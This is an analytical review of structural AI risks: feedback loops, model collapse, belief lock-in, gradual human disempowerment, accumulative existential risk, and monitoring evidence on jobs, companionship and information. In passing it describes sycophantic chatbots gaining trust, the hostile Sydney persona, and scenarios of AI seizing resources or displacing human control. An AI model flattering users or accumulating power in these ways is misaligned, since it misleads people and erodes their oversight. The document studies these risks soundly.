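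The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. A network trained on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad" reproduced the tilt exactly. When the labels were random apart from the same tilt, the network classified every group as sad, because the tilt was the only pattern to learn. Beliefs about AI also mattered, as people changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of those with a person.

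A human bias of about 3 points became one of about 6 points in the next group, a loop gain of roughly 2. The experiment covered only one trip around the loop, with no second network trained on the new group's answers, so it doesn't show whether that gain would repeat. If it did, nearly everyone would call every group of faces sad after four trips. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the bias lasts. The first 50 people were much less biased after their first block of trials, which is a balancing effect.

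The same mechanism can also make people more accurate. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one made them more biased. A more realistic test, using the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion, found a smaller effect. When asked for financial managers, Stable Diffusion drew white men 85% of the time. After viewing its pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

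*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) extends the argument to language models. It cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly, and argues that the resulting decisions will enter later training data and make each new model more biased. There is good evidence that people adopt a system's bias. The claim that this makes later models more biased still needs evidence that the decisions reach the training data and that developers' filters and corrections fail to remove the bias.

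### Models trained on model output

AI systems can also form a feedback loop with little human involvement. Language models write text that ends up on the web, and developers collect text from the web to train new models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as the degradation that follows when one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. Models lose rare material first. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 items, a random sample of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learned only from a sample that missed the phrase would never produce it, so later models trained on that model's output couldn't learn it either.

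To test this, they further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next generation, and so on. They ran the experiment five times and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. With none of the original articles kept, they report losing performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

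Loop gain helps explain why keeping some real data matters so much. Suppose each model passes on all of its errors and adds one new unit of error. If every model learns only from its predecessor, the gain is 1, and errors reach 50 units after 50 generations. If half of the training data is always real, the gain is 0.5 and errors level off at 2 units. Real training is much messier, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found roughly this pattern. Error kept growing when each generation's data replaced the last, but levelled off when real and synthetic data accumulated together. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it proves that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

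Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and showed that much of the dispute was about words. Some researchers counted any loss of performance as collapse, while others meant that errors grow without limit, so a loss that levels off is collapse only on the first definition. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that the alarming experiments were unrealistic, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They judged that catastrophic collapse is unlikely but that models will lose some rare material, and that nobody knows how much or how fast.

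This seems the best reading of the evidence. The remaining danger is more structural. A developer can protect itself by keeping an archive of older human writing, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading companies already have such archives. But no single developer can keep AI-generated text off the web for everyone else, or recover human writing that nobody collected. A separate paper, *Position* (2026), argues that communities whose languages have little text online have the most to lose, although it grants that the real situation may be better than small experiments suggest.

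Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations, with 50,000 passages in each. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who checked only the early generations would have seen an improvement. Selection for usefulness acted as a balancing loop, since keeping the 70% of passages that did best on tests such as question answering sustained the score, but keeping a random 70% did not.

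These experiments follow one model at a time, and Guo and colleagues replaced the training text in every generation. On the real web, thousands of models learn from one another's output. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) compares this to an epidemic in which contaminated data infect models, which then contaminate more data. It cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain AI-written or AI-modified text. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* offers a more hopeful theory, which predicts that successive learners can settle on well-structured data, but its networks are much simpler than language models.

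### The lock-in of beliefs

People's beliefs could also become less varied. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that chatbots learn opinions from their users, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from users who are now more confident. The paper calls the end state lock-in, in which a belief has become dominant and persistent while its alternatives have faded.

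In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, whose only information comes from the people. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier, so everyone keeps counting the same evidence again. λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group locks into a false belief if

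(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is a loop gain. The AI's confidence passes to N − 1 people, who each weight it by λ₂, and the AI weights it by λ₁ when it returns. With 100 people and a weight of 0.1 in each direction, the gain is about 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the gain. At 0.9, the groups approached the truth, and at 1.0 they still did but became overconfident. At 1.1, every group converged on a false answer.

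Qiu and colleagues point out that people give less weight to each source as the number of sources grows, so the condition may be harder to meet than it looks with millions of users. The danger would also be smaller if the AI had knowledge of its own or if people checked facts elsewhere, and the model includes neither. Flattery could increase the danger. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, in which chatbots that agreed too readily with users gained more of their trust, which would correspond to a larger λ₂.

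In a second test, Qiu and colleagues replaced the equations with conversations between copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano. One hundred copies played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and another played an authority that summarised their views back to them. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. But the simulated people were told to trust the authority, received no new evidence about the world, and did not talk to one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the result would carry over to real people.

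The third test used 837,989 real conversations from 167,062 people who used ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

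This evidence is suggestive at best. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so a change after the switch may not come from retraining on users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run. Even a confirmed drop would only show a change in what people type into a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe or how they vote.

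### When loops share a link

Studying feedback loops one at a time can underestimate the danger if several loops share a variable. Suppose an increase in trust in AI advice leads to more trust through two routes, each with a gain of 0.6, meaning that each unit of added trust produces another 0.6 units. Either route alone would turn an initial increase of 1 into a total of 2.5. Together they have a gain of 1.2, and the total grows until some part of the system saturates. Breaking either loop would limit the total to 2.5 again.

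*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes such loops in organisations that ask language models for help with strategy and policy. Advice is attractive because these problems are hard, which also makes bad advice difficult to recognise. When errors go undetected, managers trust the AI too much, so they supervise it less and use it more. Other organisations then take its widespread use as a sign that it works. Pilditch argues that these loops turn steady harm from errors into accelerating harm. The harm accelerates only if the loops' combined gain exceeds 1, which would be very hard to measure from inside any one organisation.

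Engineers can design the response to a feedback loop in advance when the loop involves a single product. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with cooking. "Take a bowl" is harmless advice until the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. They propose a filter that predicts how the person might respond and changes the advice before the chatbot gives it, because the system must act on a danger as well as detect it. A company can build such a filter into its own chatbot, but no single operator could install one for loops that run through the economy, culture and the state.

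## The argument that people could gradually lose influence

Some researchers argue that feedback loops across the economy, culture and government could eventually cause people to lose control over their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over society through many small changes rather than a sudden AI takeover. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does what its owner asks. It would be a structural risk because a company or country that refused to take part would probably lose ground to rivals that went ahead.

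The argument rests on five premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and consent.
2. AI can replace much of that participation.
3. Competition rewards organisations that make the replacement.
4. A loss of influence in one domain makes it harder to correct losses in the others.
5. The result may be irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well and even grow richer while having less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

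### Premise 1: institutions depend on people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have a less visible influence because institutions can't work without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter even more. Governments need workers to pay taxes, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has also given governments reasons to fund schools and extend political rights.

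This dependence could weaken if governments raised less of their tax revenue from wages. Suppose a general strike halves wages for a year. A government that raises 80% of its revenue from wages loses 40% of the total. A government that raises 5% from wages and the rest from AI companies loses only 2.5%, so it can more easily ignore the strikers.

The closest real cases are "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. *Position*, a 2026 paper that proposes a tax on AI usage, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it obscures the real worry, which is that citizens have little leverage if a generous rentier government stops being generous. Oil income alone doesn't determine whether a government answers to its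 citizens. Norway has stayed a democracy despite its oil wealth, although it also taxes wages heavily.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, because ordinary people already have little effective influence. Mowshowitz thinks the influence they do have comes from what they could do if the government ignored them, including refusing to work. This is a good objection to relying on taxes alone, but it supports the broader premise, because AI could make refusing to work harmless to the government.

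In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine dependence with a mathematical model in which families of AI systems compete to spread. Some systems use part of their resources to help people, which slows their spread. Systems in the same family share software and computers, so one fault can disable many at once, and people then choose which to restore. If people mostly restore the helpful ones, helpfulness protects systems against the effects of these faults and can become common.

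In this model, however, helpfulness survives only if AI systems rely enough on people to recover and people are good enough at telling which systems are helpful. Checking this takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. The model supports premise 1 only under certain conditions, and it concerns the spread of AI systems rather than taxes or armies.

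### Premise 2: AI can replace people's participation

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, including any new jobs that appear. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so a collapse in wages would reduce people's influence as customers as well as workers.

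The spread of harmful cultural ideas has been limited by their need for living people to pass them on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep it in circulation. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

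Even without wages, people might keep their influence if they owned the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that all income would go to human owners if AI systems earned no wages. AI advisers could invest the money for them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems did earn at more than 50%. The post predicts that economic power will become highly concentrated among people, but not that everyone will be disempowered.

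In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's investments grow by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 30%, after ten years the family is 63% richer, but its share of total wealth has fallen by 88%. A good AI adviser would move the money into faster-growing companies, if the law allowed it. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* noted that most people in the US and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

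Owners can also lose control of money that is formally theirs. In the same discussion, Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from medieval customs collectors. Kings once had a large say in how to spend the revenue, and now they have almost none. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed. The ownership objection seems correct in that a small elite could keep its power for a long time, but it is much less reassuring for people who own too little to live on.

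### Premise 3: competition rewards the replacement

A firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. AI systems are also easy to copy, while a new human expert needs years of training. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. Expecting automation can itself speed it up, since students and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes much the same process, in which businesses need more and more AI to keep pace with AI-run operations, and each decision to hand over control looks sensible.

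*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI aligned with human interests could govern more competently and less selfishly than people do, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. Kulveit responded by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship, while if it served the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge might come to approve whatever it proposed.

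The post also argues that competition is probably not strong enough to disempower the people at the top. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the US and China. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders of the danger, and the leaders would be in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

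Repeating the safety-testing game between firms A and B every year shows when repetition helps. Suppose that each firm stops testing for good once it sees the other cut. A firm that cuts then gains 2 this year (12 instead of 10) and loses 6 in every later year (4 instead of 10). If it values each year's earnings at a fraction d of the previous year's, testing is at least as good when

2 ≤ 6d/(1 − d),

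which means that d must be at least 0.25. Most firms are more patient than that. But the calculation assumes that the rival can see the cheating and is still strong enough to retaliate next year. If one year's head start gives a lasting lead, the threat of retaliation is empty.

AI advisers might help ordinary people too. Ryan Greenblatt and others recommend giving each person an AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by Kulveit or a co-author, accepts that this would help somewhat but points out that companies and states would have representatives as well. Today a person who sues a large company faces other people and can sometimes outwit them, but a company with AI lawyers could buy more computing power than its opponent. Its AI systems would also share one goal, while citizens' AI systems would have to reconcile millions of different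 goals.

A commenter under that post asked why companies would do things catastrophic for their own shareholders, which the argument about unequal representatives doesn't explain. Whether weaker representatives could still bargain for tolerable terms is an empirical question. ACS, Kulveit's research group, tried to study it by having AI systems negotiate with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

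Advisers also need to tell people unwelcome truths to be useful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case against its own position by imagining about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattery. Truthful systems make the companies look bad, so the companies gradually stop offering them, and eventually even their own staff lack honest advice. The post calls this story coherent but unlikely, partly because AI must be accurate wherever customers can check it, and that accuracy may carry over to other subjects.

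### Premise 4: losses in one domain weaken correction in others

Governments, markets and culture normally limit one another's failures, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between them can also spread a failure from one to the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

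Even a well-meant correction can move the problem from one part of society to another. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it for income just as it stops depending on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because keeping the economy aligned with people's interests now requires keeping the government aligned with them too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year. Kulveit replied that the state would still have to enforce property rights. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them cannot start again the way someone with a job can.

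Raising the money may also be difficult. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that, like the United Kingdom, imports most of its AI. Much of the new income goes to the owners of AI technology, who may be abroad, so its government may struggle to tax it. The simulation is evidence about who can collect the money, but it doesn't show whether governments would stop sharing it.

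A summary from MIT describes a formal model of another way correction could weaken. When AI gives people good answers, they have less reason to learn for themselves, but their learning also maintains the knowledge everyone shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off because shared knowledge decays. The model bears on premise 4 because voters and officials need that knowledge to notice mistakes, and on premise 5 because the decay has a tipping point.

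A loss of influence in one domain may not spread to others. Connections between domains can also protect people, as when voters with money defend the laws that keep them prosperous. Whether a small loss grows or fades depends on the loop gain, which nobody has measured for society as a whole.

### Premise 5: the loss may be irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI doesn't by itself meet these conditions. For example, a country whose hospitals need AI doesn't meet them if its parliament can still change how the hospitals work.

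Kulveit and colleagues think people could also lose the means to regain their influence. Revolt has always been the last resort against a bad government, but AI surveillance could help officials stop protests before they grow, and autonomous weapons would fire on a crowd even when soldiers might refuse. In Lo and Zhao's model, the danger depends heavily on whether AI can recover from failures without people. If it can, a shrinking human population has less to offer, helpful behaviour becomes rarer, and the decline can speed up. If it can't, the decline also weakens AI, which prevents it from driving people to extinction.

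The main objection is that people would fight back long before they lost their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include reinforcing feedback loops but leave out balancing ones, such as public backlash. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers went on strike over AI in 2023. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. Jedlička therefore expects serious conflict rather than a smooth loss of influence.

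Adoption may also be slow in some places. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. Cautious countries could learn from the mistakes of others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind, so that the most powerful economies are the ones where people have the least influence.

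*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because the process would be slow, most of the work can wait until it has begun, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help them solve it. That is reasonable if the warning signs appear while people still have leverage. A strike, for example, works while the employer needs the strikers, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking revolts was often short-lived. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and none of these works estimates how long people could resist effectively.

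### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route to catastrophe, called accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about existential risk from AI instead concerns decisive risk, in which a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

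Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have destroyed trust, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without these earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

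| | Main cause | Final shock | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisive risk** | One extremely powerful AI system | The system's own actions | Extinction or permanent ruin |
| **Accumulative risk** | Many AI-related harms that weaken society | A further event, such as a cyberattack | Collapse |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | AI replaces people's work and decisions | None needed | People lose influence, perhaps in a thriving economy |

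In practice, the two risks would have different warning signs. Crashes and failing institutions would suggest accumulative risk, but people might lose influence even while growth is high and crime is low. The two risks can also overlap, since a society that people no longer control may be worse at repairing itself.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so why would this collapse be permanent? Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a crisis could reach everyone, but it doesn't show that survivors could never rebuild. Jedlička criticises this scenario too for leaving out resistance and recovery. That is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, though it doesn't explain what causes them or why they fail.

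### Proposed indicators

Researchers would need to measure people's influence to know whether it is declining. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) instead counts decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree.

In a committee of five people that votes by majority, any three members form a smallest decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they take three, one contains no people. Moon and Boudreaux track the size, membership and distribution of these coalitions over time. People can also lose influence without losing seats if an AI system chooses which options reach the committee, so they model control of the agenda as a separate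 pathway.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Kulveit and colleagues | 2 |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Kulveit and colleagues | 2 and 3 |
| Use of AI in lobbying and financial regulation | Kulveit and colleagues | 4 |
| Number of people in the smallest decisive coalitions | Moon and Boudreaux | 2 |
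| Ability to return decisions to people | Moon and Boudreaux | 5 |

The model also has an end point at which a single smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI system, so analysts also need to look at who belongs to it.

Several of these indicators measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may still be getting exactly what they want. It suggests sending human supervisors decisions that they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. A commenter added that this would miss supervisors who notice an error but keep quiet because they fear legal liability.

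*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs in real conversations with chatbots. It treats following AI advice as disempowerment only in some cases, such as when the advice distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't authentically their own. The paper links this to premise 3 by arguing that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while their AI distorts their members' judgement, important work may drift away from human values even though people still do some of it. Studying conversations can reveal the distortion, but testing the rest of the argument would require following those teams at work and comparing their decisions with those of people working without AI.

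*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it before the worst effects occur. The most direct test of premise 5 may be for an organisation to periodically hand a task back to its staff and record whether they still have the skills and authority to do it.

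## What monitoring of AI's effects on society has found

For any suspected structural risk, monitoring must establish whether something has changed, whether AI caused the change, and whether the change feeds back on itself. Repeating the same measurement can reveal a change. Showing that AI caused it also requires a good estimate of what would have happened without AI, and showing a feedback loop requires tracing the effect back to its source. Most of the available data can at best show that something changed, and some widely reported figures don't show a change at all.

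### Entry-level work and training

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

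From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The decline among young workers came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, since departures also fell.

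There is a change, at least among ADP's clients, but it is much less clear that AI caused it. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Exposed jobs also tend to employ graduates. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap fell to 9 points once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education. That adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as early indicators, not estimates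 of AI's effect.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. In records from 21 states, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 13% in the most exposed industries between 2022 and late 2025, and rose by about 9% in the others. After allowing for a smaller gap among 35- to 44-year-olds, the relative loss was about 16%. But the same calculation gives a loss of between 15% and 18% for the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, whereas recently their employment has held roughly steady.

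Estimates from a monthly household survey were less stable. The relative loss was about 12% when Meng and Chen compared national totals, but only about 2%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally.

Studies of employers that have adopted AI should be more informative, but their results conflict. Meng and Chen cite one study that found slower junior hiring at these firms and a Danish study that found no such decline for early-career workers. Freelance platforms allow a clearer before-and-after comparison because clients can change whom they hire within days. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one platform that found writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. AI is probably one reason young people are struggling to enter exposed occupations, but nobody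 has measured how much it contributes.

Students may already be reacting to AI. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), US enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. The National Student Clearinghouse also reported declines in computing enrolment the year before, ranging from 3.6% to 14.0% depending on the type of institution.

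The decline may have other causes. Michigan Public (2026) linked the 2025 decline to a fall in international students as well as to AI. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) adds affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans. These factors don't explain the 2026 figures very well, because two-year colleges enrol relatively few international students, and rising costs should also have reduced enrolment in health courses, which grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. Fear of AI is a better explanation, but it could reduce computing enrolment even if AI had not replaced any programmers.

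The data don't show whether these changes feed back on themselves, but they could do so in either direction. Firms that hire fewer juniors now will have fewer experienced staff later, which may give them more reason to automate. This loop would be structural, because a firm that kept training juniors would bear the cost while its rivals hired them away. But if fewer students choose computing, those who do will face less competition for jobs. This balancing loop has a long delay, since most students who avoided a four-year computing degree in 2026 would have graduated around 2030.

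### Advice and company

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey of roughly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The survey found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. A separate survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, also found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). The agreement makes the level more believable, but neither survey had an earlier round for comparison, so they can't show whether AI companionship is becoming more common.

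In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This could happen even if AI made nobody lonelier, because lonely people may have more reason to turn to it for company. For example, if 250 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and 150 of the lonely ones and 180 of the others use AI for company, then 33% of the group use it, as in the survey. About 45% of the users would be lonely, compared with 15% of the non-users.

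*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, gives the exact sample size as 15,925 and reports that digital contact more often added to real friendships than replaced them. That finding is about contact with people, so it may not hold for AI companions.

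AI companies have better data because they can study real conversations. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users, and signs of acute crises such as psychosis or mania in about 0.07%. With 700 million weekly users, that is roughly a million and half a million people, respectively. But some people would have such crises whether or not they used a chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use it, or information about users' condition before they started using it.

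Studies disagree about how AI companions affect loneliness. Bengio and colleagues report that some link heavy use to more loneliness and less contact with other people, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and some find no measurable effect. They also cite evidence that vulnerable people tend to use AI more heavily. The link between heavy use and loneliness could exist only because lonely people use AI more. In that case, both findings would reflect the same effect, and they would not show that loneliness and AI use reinforce each other.

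There is somewhat stronger evidence that relying on AI can weaken a skill. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues describe, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began working with it. This comparison is more informative than a survey because it is known when the clinicians started using AI, although changes in patients or workload over those months could also have contributed. Another study, of 666 people, linked heavier AI use to lower scores for critical thinking, but the participants rated themselves, and people who dislike demanding mental work may use AI more. If clinicians who lost some of their skill then relied on AI more, a feedback loop would form, but it would take a longer study to establish this.

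### Sameness of ideas and text

Researchers have no routine record of how varied people's ideas are, as they do for payrolls and college enrolment. The best field evidence so far is probably Qiu and colleagues' study of ChatGPT conversations, in which variety rose or fell depending on the model. These changes may partly reflect differences in who chose each model, or shifts in topics with the news.

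Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had help from a chatbot shifted both their writing and their own opinions towards its suggestions. This is evidence that a chatbot can make its users' writing and opinions somewhat more alike. How much this matters across a society depends on whether different chatbots push people in the same direction.

An example with invented numbers shows why it is worth testing how similar different models' answers are. Suppose that people who think of a business idea unaided choose evenly among 20 possibilities, so two people chosen at random have the same idea 5% of the time. If half of them instead take a chatbot's idea, and every chatbot offers the same one, the figure rises to about 29%. If half of the chatbot users get a different idea from a second chatbot, it rises only to about 16%. A developer could make its own chatbot more original,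 but its share of users would limit how much that helped.

Such a test would still measure the models and not the people who use them. Users reject suggestions, edit them and combine them with their own ideas. A convincing study would compare the work of people with and without access to AI over several years. To test for feedback, it would also have to check whether the more uniform work enters the training data of later models and makes their answers more alike.

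### The supply of reliable information

AI has clearly changed how much text people can produce, and the earlier projection suggests that most new web pages may contain some text that AI wrote or modified. The cause is easy to identify because the text would not exist in that form without AI. However, a page that AI helped to write may be accurate, so the share of such pages does not measure reliability.

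Reliability is also hard to define. Imagine 1,000 human-written pages on a medical topic, of which 5% are wrong. AI then adds 3,000 pages, of which 4% are wrong. The share of wrong pages falls from 5% to 4.25%, but their number rises from 50 to 170. Readers are better off if they pick pages at random, but worse off if someone collects the false ones to support a campaign. Monitoring therefore has to measure what people read and believe as well as what is online.

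Bengio and colleagues find evidence that AI can make medicine and science easier to understand and help people discuss divisive subjects constructively, but that it can also introduce subtle errors and tell users what they want to hear. They describe the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. Many cases of scams and other criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe such uses are.

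If people get answers from chatbots and visit the original sources less often, publishers may have less money for reporting, which would leave later chatbots with poorer sources. To test for this feedback effect, researchers would need data on publishers' visitors and spending as well as the accuracy of chatbots' answers over the same period.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

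Bengio and colleagues draw cautious conclusions about the two risks they call systemic. On work, they cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. A job is exposed if AI could perform or assist with some of its tasks, so these figures don't predict how many jobs will disappear. Economists disagree about job losses mainly because they have different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether enough new kinds of work will appear.

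On human autonomy, they find early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny. They also take seriously the possibility that many small losses of autonomy add up and weaken institutions, but call it "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods to detect it.

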